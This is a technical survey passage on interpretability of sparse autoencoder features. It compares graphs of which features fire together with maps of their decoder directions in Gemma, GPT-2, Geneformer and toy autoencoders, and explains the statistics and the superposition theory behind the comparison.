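Another problem is that many models receive a special start-of-text marker before the first word, and a set of features can fire on it regardless of what follows. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found so much co-activation on this marker that their search settled on a very high cutoff for links. They fixed this by ignoring special tokens when counting. GPT-2 Small did not have the problem because the data used to train its SAEs did not include the marker. The effect could be worse when the windows are whole documents, since every document begins with the marker and the features that fire on it would share every window. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) similarly reports that a set of "first-token" features confounded its measurements of which features fire on nouns, verbs and other word classes.

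PMI is least reliable for rare features. *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures* (Role and Nadif, 2011) describes its tendency to give very high scores to pairs that include a rare word. The same happens with features. Suppose one feature fires in a single window out of 10,000, another fires in 100, and they coincide once. PMI is 6.6 bits, well above pair A's 4.9, even though the features share only one window. Phi is 0.10 and Jaccard 0.01. The probability of this happening by chance is only 1%, but a million such pairs would produce about 10,000 chance coincidences. Normalised PMI is 0.50, which is below pair A's score but still high for one coincidence. A common precaution is to require a minimum number of shared windows before scoring a pair.

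More text helps too, but large SAEs need a lot of it. *MetaSAEs* (2026) uses phi to measure co-occurrence in an SAE with 65,536 features for Gemma 2 9B, and warns that its sample of 5 million tokens gave wide confidence intervals. An SAE of that size has about 2 billion pairs of features. If two unrelated features each fire on one token in 10,000, each would fire about 500 times in 5 million tokens, and the expected number of tokens on which both fire is 0.05. A count of zero is therefore no evidence that they fire together less often than chance, and a count of one is 20 times the expected number.

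None of these measures can correct for the choice of corpus. Suppose 100 of 10,000 windows come from a programming forum, and two features fire only in those windows, each in half of them and independently of the other. Each feature fires in 50 windows and both fire in 25, so phi is 0.50 and PMI is 6.6 bits. Both scores are higher than pair A's, but the whole association comes from mixing forum posts with other text, because within the forum one feature's firing doesn't help predict the other's.

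Jiang and colleagues found links of this kind in a sample of 5,000 texts from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Features for questions and answers occurred with features for software, and biographical features occurred with features for lists of categories. When the researchers read the texts, they found that the first link came from discussions in the style of the website StackExchange, and the second from Wikipedia articles, which carry category labels at the bottom. Both sites are major sources for the Pile, so a corpus without them might have neither link.

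Jiang and colleagues made use of this dependence because they wanted to learn about the text. To test the method, they added ten generated texts to 990 from the Pile. The generated texts contained planted combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis and the rules of baseball in slang. Feature pairs for these combinations appeared among those with high scores and dissimilar labels. A language model that searched the same texts for correlations found the planted ones only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. Co-activation can therefore detect a pattern that occurs in about 1% of the documents or less. This sensitivity gives someone studying the model a reason to repeat the count on a second corpus and trust the links that appear in both.

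Scores for single pairs also can't separate direct links from indirect ones. A feature for statistical significance and one for citations may fire together only because both accompany a feature for scientific papers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) addresses this with an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets. It describes all the features at once:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

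Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ fires and -1 if it doesn't. $h_i$ accounts for how often the feature fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures the link that remains between two features once the others are taken into account. In the example, the links to "scientific papers" would be strong and the link between significance and citations would be close to zero. The model also handles very frequent features, which get a large $h_i$ but weak links. The correction works only if the SAE has a feature for the common cause. If no feature represents scientific papers, the indirect link will still look direct. Because the model has a separate $J_{ij}$ for every pair, the shortage of data for rare features is still just as much of a problem.

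### A biology textbook from sentence to chapter

Winnicki and colleagues show what a graph can look like when the corpus is narrow and the windows come in several sizes. They used the textbook *Concepts of Biology* and SAEs for a Gemma model with about 65,000 features per layer. (They also made a second kind of graph, of how features in one layer contribute to those in the next.)

Before making any graph, the researchers removed generic features. Many of the features that fire on a biology textbook respond to punctuation, formatting or the general style of textbooks. To filter these out, the researchers also ran a world history textbook and a geology textbook through the model. They shortlisted features that were more active in the biology book than in the other two, or that concentrated in particular chapters. An automated judge then checked each feature against example sentences to decide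 whether the concept was visible there, belonged to biology and was distinctive. This filtering removes most of the very frequent features that would otherwise inflate Jaccard similarity.

The basic window was the sentence. A feature counted as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeded its own threshold, and as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if at least one sentence there contained it. At each of the four window sizes, the researchers scored pairs of features by Jaccard similarity and kept each feature's strong neighbours.

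They then compared the graphs with the book's own divisions, assigning each feature to the chapter and subchapter where it was most prominent. Alignment in the table below measures how well groups in the graph match those divisions, and can exceed 1. The last column is the average distance between features of the same chapter divided by the average distance between features of different chapters, so lower is better.

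| Window | Chapter alignment | Subchapter alignment | Link weight within a chapter | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 2.01 | 0.85 | 87% | 0.83 |
| Paragraph | 2.19 | 0.84 | 81% | 0.78 |
| Subchapter | 1.11 | 0.23 | 58% | 0.85 |
| Chapter | 1.00 | 0.25 | 23% | 0.98 |

Sentence and paragraph windows recovered the book's structure far better than longer windows did, even though that structure was its division into chapters. Winnicki and colleagues explain that short windows preserve more of the local co-activation. The rule for longer windows probably also contributes, because one stray sentence can make a feature count as present in a whole chapter, the same as a feature that fires on every page. A textbook also has few chapters, so many pairs of features will have nearly the same pattern of presence across them.

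The sentence graph also showed finer divisions. The researchers plotted each chapter's activity on the same layout of the graph, and the chapters on inheritance, biotechnology, the endocrine system and the respiratory system occupied separate regions. The four subchapters on the respiratory system overlapped within their region but peaked in different places. Some features, which the researchers call bridge concepts, lay between regions and linked neighbouring topics.

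The match with the book's chapters is partly a result of the filter, which favoured features that concentrate in particular chapters. It's hard to tell how much the filter contributed without scores for a graph of unfiltered features. But the filter can't explain the difference between window sizes, because all four graphs used the same features.

The researchers also had an automated system label the links, using sentences in which both features fired and sentences in which only one did. One link joined a feature described as "yellow" to a feature for national parks. Most of the sentences in which both fired were about Yellowstone. A reader who saw only the two descriptions might infer a connection between parks and a colour, and would need those sentences to see that the connection is a place name.

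## Do the two maps agree?

The two maps agree much better about large groups of features than about individual neighbours. In the main test on a language model, features that fire in the same stretches of text tended to lie in the same broad region of activation space, far more than expected by chance. But in graphs from 2026 that show which features help predict each other, individual links have little relation to cosine similarity, except between near-duplicates.

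Neither result follows from the way SAEs work. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that one kind of similarity can be at its highest while the other is at its lowest, even when the reconstruction is perfect, so we have to measure how far they agree in a real model.

### The lobes of Gemma-2-2b

Li and colleagues published the main direct test in the journal *Entropy* in March 2025, after a first version in 2024. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, near the middle of the model. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model and SAE, using at most 1,024 tokens from each and cutting these into blocks of 256, so their counts come from at most 200,000 blocks.

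They then grouped the features twice with spectral clustering, first using only co-occurrence scores such as phi, then using only the cosines between decoder directions. They called the co-occurrence groups "lobes", after the regions of an animal brain where neurons with similar functions sit close together. If the comparison holds, features in the same lobe should also be close in activation space.

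One test compared the two groupings through their mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's group on one map reduces uncertainty about its group on the other. Two random groupings have some mutual information by accident, so the researchers used an adjusted version:

$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H_1 + H_2) - E[I]}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information of the two groupings, $E[I]$ is its expected value for random groupings with the same group sizes, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the groupings' entropies. Each entropy measures how uncertain a feature's group is before you know its group in the other grouping. The result is 1 if the groupings are identical and 0 on average if they are unrelated.

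In the other test, the researchers checked whether a feature's direction is enough to predict its lobe. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the direction's coordinates, on 80% of the features and tested it on the rest. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for each lobe so that a large lobe cannot dominate the result.

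Li and colleagues compared the result of each test with a chance baseline. For the first test, they shuffled the labels of the cosine groups among the features. For the second, they replaced every decoder direction with a random one and retrained the classifier. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations from these baselines, respectively. Of the five co-occurrence scores they tried, phi gave the closest match between the maps in both tests.

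The clearest lobe responded to code and mathematics, and it appeared with all five scores. To learn what each lobe responded to, the researchers ran another 10,000 documents and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features firing on each block of text. They then used the Pile's source labels to count how often each lobe came first for each type of document. With three lobes, one came first disproportionately often on code and mathematics. Another was more active on chat comments and parliamentary proceedings, and the third on scientific papers. In the flattened picture of the decoder directions, the code and mathematics features occupied a separate region.

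### How much agreement is 954 standard deviations?

A result 954 standard deviations from chance rules out coincidence, but the two maps may still agree only modestly. With thousands of features, even modest agreement is very unlikely to arise by chance.

In an invented example, each map divides 16,384 features into two equal groups. About 50% of the features would land in matching groups if the maps were unrelated, but here just over 64% do. The mutual information between the maps is 0.041 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), or about 6% of the maximum of 0.693. If the labels were shuffled repeatedly, the mutual information would have a standard deviation of about 0.00004 nats. The result is therefore about 954 standard deviations from chance, even though more than a third of the features are in groups that don't match.

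The amount of agreement behind a given number of standard deviations depends on how many groups there are, so this is not a reconstruction of the real result. With ten equal groups, 954 standard deviations would correspond to about 16% of the maximum. Li and colleagues show the amounts of agreement in plots but quote only the significance in the text, so readers tend to remember the number that is least informative about how similar the maps are. The smaller figure of 74 for the second test doesn't mean a weaker link, because that test used only a fifth of the features and accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

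The second test can also succeed when features of the same kind are only slightly more similar than random pairs. Suppose every code feature's direction has a component of 0.05 along some shared axis, every English feature's direction has a component of -0.05 along it, and the directions are otherwise random. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, each component varies by chance by about 0.02, so a classifier that used this axis would sort about 99% of the features correctly. Yet the shared axis adds only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 to the average cosine between two code features, about an eighth of the standard deviation for random pairs. A classifier can combine evidence of this small component across thousands of features, whereas a nearest-neighbour list is based on comparing one pair at a time.

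Some of the agreement between the maps could come from how often features fire rather than from subject matter, and neither baseline took this into account. Phi can be high only for features that fire about equally often, so the lobes may partly sort features by frequency. Directions may do so too. An appendix to the paper measures, for another SAE on the same layer, how each feature's direction lines up with the main axes along which the model's activations vary. When the features are sorted by frequency, the third at one end differs from the rest. Shuffling labels only among features that fire about equally often would test whether frequency contributes to the agreement. It's unlikely to account for the whole result, since a difference in frequency alone wouldn't explain why one lobe is more active on code.

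According to the paper's summary, groups of co-occurring features are also close in space "at coarse enough scale". Someone who knows that a feature is in the code region of the geometric map can therefore reasonably guess that it fires on code, but this coarse agreement doesn't establish that they can also guess which particular features fire alongside it.

### From lobes to neighbours

For that problem, the natural measure is neighbour overlap. Take a feature's 20 nearest neighbours by cosine and its 20 strongest partners by phi, and count how many features appear in both lists. If the maps of an SAE with 16,384 features were unrelated, the expected number would be

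$$\frac{20 \times 20}{16{,}383} \approx 0.02$$

so most features would have no shared neighbours at all.

Suppose that 6 of a feature's 20 nearest geometric neighbours are also among its 20 strongest co-activation partners. That is about 250 times the number expected by chance, and the probability of six or more shared neighbours by chance is less than one in a trillion. The maps are clearly related around this feature. But the other 14 neighbours are not among its strongest partners, so a list of the features most likely to fire alongside it would be 70% wrong if it were taken from the geometric map.

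A far smaller overlap would also pass a significance test, so two maps can be related beyond doubt and still be mostly different. In an invented example where features share only one neighbour out of 20 on average, the maps differ in 95% of their links, but the total overlap across the SAE is still hundreds of standard deviations above chance.

A real measurement would also depend on the window, because changing the window changes a feature's co-activation partners but not its geometric neighbours. A high cutoff, such as the one in Clarke and colleagues' graph, leaves most features with no partners, so overlap is undefined for them.

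Li and colleagues ranked each feature's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and computed phi between the feature and each neighbour. As a baseline, they computed phi between the feature and a randomly chosen one. At layer 12, neighbours with higher cosine tended to have higher phi, so the relation between the maps isn't confined to large groups. The pattern was weaker at layer 0, the start of the model. The relation between the two maps therefore varies even within one model, and a result from a middle layer may not hold for an early one.

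A higher average phi can still hide many exceptions. Zhang and Wang found that even among the closest pairs on the geometric map, where agreement should be easiest to find, about a fifth had features that fired in largely separate places.

### Links that remain when the other features are known

A raw co-activation score includes every reason why two features share a window, and a common topic is often enough. Graphs of conditional dependence are stricter. They keep a link between two features only if one still helps to predict the other once the remaining features are known. The Ising model, which gives every pair of features its own coupling, is one way to make such a graph. Another is nodewise LASSO, a method that treats the features one at a time and predicts each from the others:

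$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(f_i(t)-\sum_{j\neq i}\beta_{ij}\, f_j(t)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}|\beta_{ij}|$$

Here $f_i(t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on sample $t$, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in predicting it. The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that sets most weights to exactly zero. The features with nonzero weights become the neighbours of feature $i$.

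Like the Ising model, this removes indirect links. Suppose features for statistical significance and citations fire together only because both accompany a "scientific papers" feature. Once "scientific papers" is among the predictors, "citations" doesn't improve the prediction of "significance", so its weight falls to zero.

If two features are near-duplicates, each is the best predictor of the other, so the link between them survives. But the LASSO needs only one of them to predict a third feature related to both, and which one it picks can change from one sample to the next. The LASSO can therefore drop real links, which is one reason to repeat the procedure.

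A preliminary run on Gemma-2-27b, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2b, applied nodewise LASSO to an SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 10, using web text. To save computation, it shortlisted each feature's candidate neighbours by correlation. It then kept a link only if LASSO selected each feature as a predictor of the other. It repeated this on 30 random samples, each paired with a null trial that shuffled every feature's activations separately. Shuffling destroys any relation between features, so any links found in a null trial are false.

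| Repeats in which a link appears | Links found | False links expected |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

In the first row, about 96% of the links that appeared at least once could be noise. Requiring a second appearance cut the expected share of false links to about 3.5% and left 57,047 links. That is less than one link per feature, although the SAE has more than 8 billion pairs of features.

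Among the retained links, link strength was only weakly correlated with the cosine between the two features. This is evidence against using cosine to judge how strong a link is. The comparison covered only linked pairs, so it doesn't show whether linked features are closer than random ones. The correlation could be weak even if nearly all linked pairs had cosines well above the random level.

The 302 links that appeared in every repeat joined 227 features, and the largest connected group had 98 of them. Some smaller groups had a recognisable grammatical theme, such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", or "which", "who" and "that" followed by a verb. Many other groups were tiny and mostly appeared to be duplicated features with high cosine similarity. The two maps do agree on these duplicates, as one would expect when features write nearly the same thing and predict each other's firing.

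The run was small for an SAE of this size, with 200 activation samples per feature. Its shortlist also depended on raw correlation, so it could remove links from the correlation graph but could not add any that the correlations had missed.

A later conference paper, *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), developed the approach further. It shortlisted candidates by the inputs on which features fire, and applied the method to SAEs for Gemma models on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and WMDP-bio, which concerns hazardous knowledge in biology. The graphs were sparse and stable under resampling, and many of their neighbourhoods linked features with related meanings. Some of the structure appeared on both bodies of text and some on only one. Neither decoder cosine nor raw correlation between activations explained the graphs well.

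The conditional graphs differ from the raw co-activation graph as well as from the geometric map, so conditioning itself accounts for some of the mismatch with geometry. If the conditional graphs had matched the raw graph, the whole mismatch would come from the difference between when features fire and which directions they point in. The method discards links that come only from a shared topic, and a shared topic defines a lobe. The geometric map could therefore match the lobes of Gemma-2-2b and still be a poor guide to conditional links.

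A small test with known groups gave a similar result. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examines concepts whose values form a continuum or a cycle, in layer 19 of the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers took the top three features each for colours, days of the week and temperature, and tested which of five similarity measures could sort the nine features into their three groups. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature fires given that the other does) separated the groups most clearly. Decoder cosine and the ordinary correlation between activation strengths both failed.

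Nine features give only 36 pairs, 9 of them within a group, so this test is too small to show how often cosine fails in general. But one measure of each kind failed here, so a co-activation measure isn't automatically better than a geometric one. When the researchers applied Ising couplings to a whole SAE, they recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. They also found a group they hadn't been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

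### A model whose geometric map looks blank

The two maps contrast most sharply in a model trained on gene activity rather than language. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, mapped the features of Geneformer, which was trained on data from about 30 million individual cells. The model reads each cell as a list of genes ordered by their activity, so genes take the place of tokens. Kendiukhov used an SAE with 4,608 features for each of the model's 18 layers.

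When Kendiukhov plotted the decoder directions with UMAP, every layer looked like a shapeless cloud. The co-activation graphs, which used PMI between features active at the same gene position, divided into 141 groups across the 18 layers, with 6 to 12 per layer. In the first layer, the groups matched recognisable biology, including cell division, immune signalling and metabolism. A second cell model, scGPT, gave a similar result, with 76 groups across 12 layers.

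An average over many pairs can hide a few close neighbours, so the two averages that Kendiukhov reports are weak evidence that the directions contain no trace of these groups. The mean cosine over all pairs was 0.0007, and pairs within a group were only 0.075 standard deviations closer than pairs from different groups. Kendiukhov attributes this to the way superposition spreads directions almost evenly. But the groups are so large that even the second average would barely change if each feature had a few close neighbours. In a group of 600 features, each feature could have four neighbours at a cosine of 0.5, and the average within the group would rise by only about 0.003. Given the spread of cosines in the atlas, that is close to the difference that Kendiukhov measured.

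The mean absolute cosine was 0.033 to 0.040, depending on the layer, compared with about 0.024 for random directions in Geneformer's 1,152 dimensions. The directions therefore have some structure, whether or not it follows the co-activation groups. The shapeless UMAP plots are better evidence than the averages that it doesn't, because UMAP works from each feature's nearest neighbours and would probably have separated large groups if those neighbours had tended to be in the same group as the feature.

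The co-activation evidence has weaknesses too. The groups covered at least 96% of the features in every layer, and Kendiukhov warns that with so few groups, two features may almost unavoidably share one. The graph for the first layer had about 446,000 links, or nearly 200 per feature. When Kendiukhov drew the graph, each group formed its own region, but the drawing method pulls linked features together, so groups in the links will appear as regions. The biological labels are more convincing, since neither the PMI scores nor the clustering used them.

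The atlas also compared features across layers, and only 67 of the 4,608 features in the first layer had a counterpart with a similar direction four layers later. Yet at least 97% of the features in the layers compared had a partner in another layer with a PMI above 3, meaning that the two fired together more than eight times as often as expected by chance. Finding one such partner among thousands of candidates is fairly easy, especially for a rare feature, but matching features by direction would still have missed nearly all of these relations.

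Results from cell models may not carry over to language models. In Gemma-2-2b, the flattened directions did show a region for code and mathematics, so geometric maps of SAE features aren't always blank.

### Grouping features by the words around them

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about decoder directions in GPT-2 Small, but it used a different kind of graph. Each feature has its own graph, in which the nodes are tokens. To build it, the researchers found the places where the feature fired strongly, took the 30 tokens that appeared most often nearby, and linked tokens that appeared there together. They then compared the graphs of 2,048 features from layer 6 and sorted the features into ten groups by the similarity of their graphs. Two features can be neighbours in this scheme without ever firing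 together, if the tokens around them are connected in similar patterns.

The resulting groups had almost nothing in common with groups based on decoder cosine. Their adjusted Rand index was 0.002, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means unrelated ones. To see which grouping was more meaningful, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues labelled each feature by the kind of characters in its tokens, such as letters or punctuation. They then measured each group's purity, the share of its features that have the group's most common label.

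| Method | Purity of groups dominated by letters | Overall purity |
|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.516 | 0.760 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.000 (no such group) | 0.754 |
| Simple token counts | 0.749 | 0.854 |

The score of zero means that grouping by cosine produced no group in which letters were the most common label. Punctuation and other symbols were the most common label in all ten groups, so the overall purity of 0.754 is just the share of such features in the sample. Grouping by the token graphs produced one group in which letters were the most common label, but they made up only 51.6% of its 161 features.

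Counting the tokens around each feature, without a graph, did better on every measure, so the researchers present the graphs as a complement to simpler methods. The comparison also favours both token methods over cosine, because the labels come from the same tokens those methods use. Decoder directions may be organised by something other than the difference between letters and punctuation, in which case they would fail this test. The text was also artificial, consisting of about 79,000 tokens generated from templates for code, web addresses, emails and passages in several languages.

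The near-zero agreement with the decoder groups doesn't depend on the labels, and it is the more useful result here. But it concerns the patterns of words around a feature. Testing whether features fire together would require a graph whose nodes are the features themselves.

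## Why would features that fire together also point the same way?

Features that fire together can end up with similar directions because a model has a limited number of dimensions. When two features usually occur together, overlapping directions save space and do little harm, since a partial signal for one is a fair sign that the other is present. If the model has enough dimensions, the overlap can disappear even though the features still fire together just as often. Two features that seldom fire together can also have similar directions if both fire alongside the same other features.

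Most of the evidence comes from systems much simpler than a language model. The oldest of these are word vectors, where researchers can calculate how word counts determine the vectors' directions.

### Appearing together and keeping the same company

Word2vec, a widely used program from 2013, learns two vectors for every word, a word vector for when the word is at the centre of a short stretch of text and a context vector for when it is one of the neighbours. Training raises the dot product of a word vector and a context vector whenever that pair of words occurs in the text. For each real pair, the program draws $k$ random pairs and lowers their dot products.

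Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, calculated where this process settles. Suppose a word and a context occur together $n$ times, and chance alone would give $n_0$. Training then includes $n$ real examples of the pair and about $k n_0$ random ones. The dot product works as an estimate of the log odds that an example is real, so its best value is

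$$w \cdot c = \log\frac{n}{k\,n_0} = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

The product is the same PMI that researchers use to score links in co-activation graphs, shifted by a constant. If a pair occurs 60 times where chance would give 2, and $k$ is 5, training includes 60 real examples of the pair and about 10 random ones. The odds that an example is real are 6 to 1, so the product is $\log 6$, or about 1.8.

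The match is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every product to be set independently. With fewer dimensions, the match can only be approximate, and errors on frequent pairs count the most.

The formula describes the product of a word vector and a context vector, but a map of words compares two *word* vectors. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that training gives similar words similar vectors. Intuitively, two words with the same neighbours should have the same products with the context vectors, and they will if their word vectors are similar.

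Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, distinguish first-order from second-order similarity. Two words have first-order similarity if they tend to appear near each other, as "coffee" and "cup" do. They have second-order similarity if they tend to appear in similar contexts, so that one could replace the other. "Coffee" and "tea" are similar in this way because people brew, pour and drink both.

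An invented example with only three words shows how far apart the two relations can be. "Coffee" and "tea" each have a PMI of 2 with "cup", which means they appear with it about seven times as often as chance would give. Every other pairing, including each word with itself, has a PMI of 0. If $k$ is 1, the $\log k$ term is zero, and two dimensions are enough to reproduce all nine values:

| Word | Word vector | Context vector |
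|---|---|---|
| coffee | (0.84, 0.84) | (0.84, -0.84) |
| tea | (0.84, 0.84) | (0.84, -0.84) |
| cup | (1.19, -1.19) | (1.19, 1.19) |

The word vector for "coffee" and the context vector for "cup" have a product of 0.84 × 1.19 + 0.84 × 1.19, or 2, as required. But the word vectors for "coffee" and "cup" are perpendicular, while those for "coffee" and "tea" are identical. So the pair that often appears together has a cosine of 0, and the pair that appears together only by chance has a cosine of 1. (Other vectors give the same nine products, and in some of them "coffee" and "cup" are not perpendicular. "Coffee" and "tea" are identical in every two-dimensional solution.)

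In real text, "coffee" and "cup" share companions such as "kitchen" and "breakfast", so their word vectors will overlap somewhat. Which words have similar vectors also depends on how context is defined. *A Simple Word Embedding Model for Lexical Substitution* (Melamud, Levy and Dagan, 2015) describes word vectors trained on grammatical relations instead of nearby words. With these vectors, "manage" tends to be near "supervise", which has the same grammatical role, rather than near "manager", which shares its topic.

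The links in a co-activation graph are first-order, meaning they join features that fire together, as "coffee" and "cup" appear together in text. If a language model arranged its features the way word2vec arranges words, features with similar lists of links would be geometric neighbours, even if they weren't linked to each other. To predict geometry from co-activation, a researcher could therefore try comparing whole rows of the co-activation table as well as single entries.

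### Correlated features in a small space

Word vectors show which relations the directions reflect, but not what a model loses by packing too many features into too few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied this loss using pairs of true features, which are variables the experimenter puts into the data. The two features in a pair were always active or absent together, but their strengths varied independently, so one could not replace the other.

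With two such pairs and two dimensions, the network placed the members of each pair at right angles, so all the unavoidable overlap fell between features from different pairs. This makes sense because leakage does damage when it reaches a feature whose exact strength matters at that moment. Members of a pair are always active together, so any overlap between them would distort both readings every time. In the same experiments, the network gave opposite directions to the members of pairs that were never active together. When one member is active, it pushes the other's readout below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero.

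A larger network represented two groups of ten correlated features in only ten dimensions, and the features within each group were again nearly perpendicular.

With three pairs in two dimensions, there was too little room for this arrangement, so the network spread the six directions out as a hexagon and put the members of each pair side by side, with a cosine of about 0.5. Leakage between neighbours is then unavoidable, but it causes no false detection if both are active anyway, whereas leakage into an unrelated feature could make an absent feature look present.

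When the features were active more often, even the hexagon became too crowded and pairs began to merge. For each merged pair, the network kept the scaled sum $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and dropped the difference. No pairs merged when features were active up to about 5% of the time. One pair had merged at roughly 5% to 15%, and all three at roughly 25% to 50%.

In these experiments, the two features in a pair always fired together, but their cosine could be 0, about 0.5 or effectively 1, depending on how many features shared the space and how often they were active.

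### When interference helps

In the hexagon, overlap between correlated features is only the least bad option, but the word autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues shows how it can help. Each training example is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that marks which of 10,000 common words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text. The autoencoder compresses this list into a much smaller number $m$ of dimensions and then rebuilds it. The words are the true features, so the researchers know exactly what the network has to store.

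Each word $j$ has a direction $w_j$, and the compressed version of a text is the sum of the directions of its words. To rebuild the entry for word $i$, the network computes

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if absent. The first term is the word's own signal. The sum is the interference from every other word in the text, each contributing in proportion to its overlap with word $i$. The bias $b_i$ is usually negative and sets a threshold.

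If words occurred independently, the interference would be noise. The network would need a vector with squared length near 1 for each word to keep the signal clear, and a negative bias to cut off the noise. But if word $j$ mostly appears in the same texts as word $i$, it contributes to the entry for word $i$ mostly when that entry should be 1, so the interference supplies part of the correct value.

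For example, the word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare in the experiment to get nearly separate dimensions. When the input was one of these words alone, the network barely reconstructed it. In ordinary texts, the network's reconstructions accounted for more than half of the variance in whether each word was present. The network reconstructed "Beatles" better in context than alone in 81% of the validation texts that contained it.

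This can work without constant false alarms. Suppose, for example, that the squared length for "Beatles" is 0.9, its overlap with each of three surnames is 0.3, and its bias is -0.8.

| Words in the text | Calculation | Readout for "Beatles" |
|---|---|---|
| "Beatles" and three surnames | 0.9 + 0.9 - 0.8 | 1.0 |
| "Beatles" alone | 0.9 - 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Three surnames, no "Beatles" | 0.9 - 0.8 | 0.1 |
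| One surname, no "Beatles" | 0.3 - 0.8, cut off at zero | 0 |

The negative bias keeps the surnames from producing a false "Beatles", but it also makes the network miss the word when it appears in an unusual place. In the usual places, the overlap compensates for the bias. The same network can therefore use helpful interference and filter out harmful interference for the same word.

### The same correlation with two dimensions and with three

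Without the ReLU, the best solution for such an autoencoder is to keep the $m$ directions along which the data vary most, known as the principal components, and drop the others.

Suppose three true features, A, B and C, each have a variance of 1. A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and C is uncorrelated with both. The three principal components are then the scaled sum of A and B (variance 1.8), C (variance 1), and the scaled difference between A and B (variance 0.2). A network with two dimensions keeps the sum and C, and drops the difference because it has the least variance.

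| | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Direction of A | (0.71, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Direction of B | (0.71, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Direction of C | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Cosine between A and B | 1 | 0 |
| Share of variance lost | 6.7% | 0% |

With two dimensions, the network rebuilds both A and B as their average. With three, it can store each feature separately, without overlap. A co-activation graph of A, B and C would be the same in both cases because the data have not changed, but the geometric map would show A and B as duplicates in the first case and as unrelated in the second.

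The cosine doesn't measure how strong the correlation is. If A and B had a correlation of only 0.1, their difference would have a variance of 0.9. That is still the smallest of the three variances, so a two-dimensional network would drop the difference, and the cosine between A and B would still be 1. Only the error would change, rising to 30% of the total variance.

With three features in two dimensions, the choice is all or nothing, but with more features the cosines can take values in between. For example, twelve directions spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine of 0.87 between neighbours and 0.5 between directions two steps apart.

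### How tight spaces and small weights favour overlap

Prieto and colleagues found that an autoencoder switched between these arrangements depending on how many dimensions it had. They used 12 artificial features whose correlations run in a cycle, like those of calendar months. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, much as a version without the ReLU did. With six to ten, it used pairs of opposite directions, and the ReLU filtered the interference. With 12, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction, so the circle disappeared even though the correlations had not changed.

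A similar effect appeared on a larger scale with Wikipedia text. When the network had 200 dimensions for 10,000 words, the directions for related words, such as names, verbs and sports terms, formed clear clusters. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker, but training the network with weight decay made them clear again. Weight decay is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights and is common in language model training.

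The formula explains why weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours overlap. Filtering requires every stored word to have a vector of length about 1, so 10,000 words need a total squared length of about 10,000. In the overlapping solution without a ReLU, the total equals the number of dimensions, which here is 200. In the small example, A and B likewise each have a squared length of 0.5 in two dimensions, compared with 1 in three. Weight decay favours overlap provided that a few principal components capture most of the variation, which is nearly true of ordinary text. In the toy data of Elhage and colleagues, every component had substantial variance, so keeping only some of them meant merging correlated pairs into points that the network could not tell apart.

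The real months also formed a circle in the word autoencoder. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and the months' positions in a network with 1,000 dimensions matched this pattern. None of the 12 directions were perpendicular, but a readout without a ReLU still recovered which months were present, explaining 98% of the variance. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with those of the months they appear with. If a text names all 12 months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel out, so a calendar does not produce a false "Christmas".

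A single network can treat different groups of words differently. As the researchers added dimensions, the months became almost perpendicular to one another, while the first ten Roman numerals stayed in order. A correlation that places features close together in one part of a map may therefore have no visible effect in another part.

The network also placed words in meaningful clusters when it reconstructed them poorly, with less than 30% of their variance explained. It had grouped them by the words they occur with before it had enough room to represent each one individually. In a map of a real language model's features, a feature could likewise sit in the right region because of its neighbours' statistics, even if its own direction were inaccurate.

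This autoencoder uses the same weights to compress and rebuild, and it ignores word order. To get closer to a language model, Prieto and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to report which words had appeared so far in a text. It formed similar clusters and arranged the months in a circle. The task still rewards storing words that occur together, so the result doesn't show how much of the geometry has the same origin in a model trained to predict the next word.

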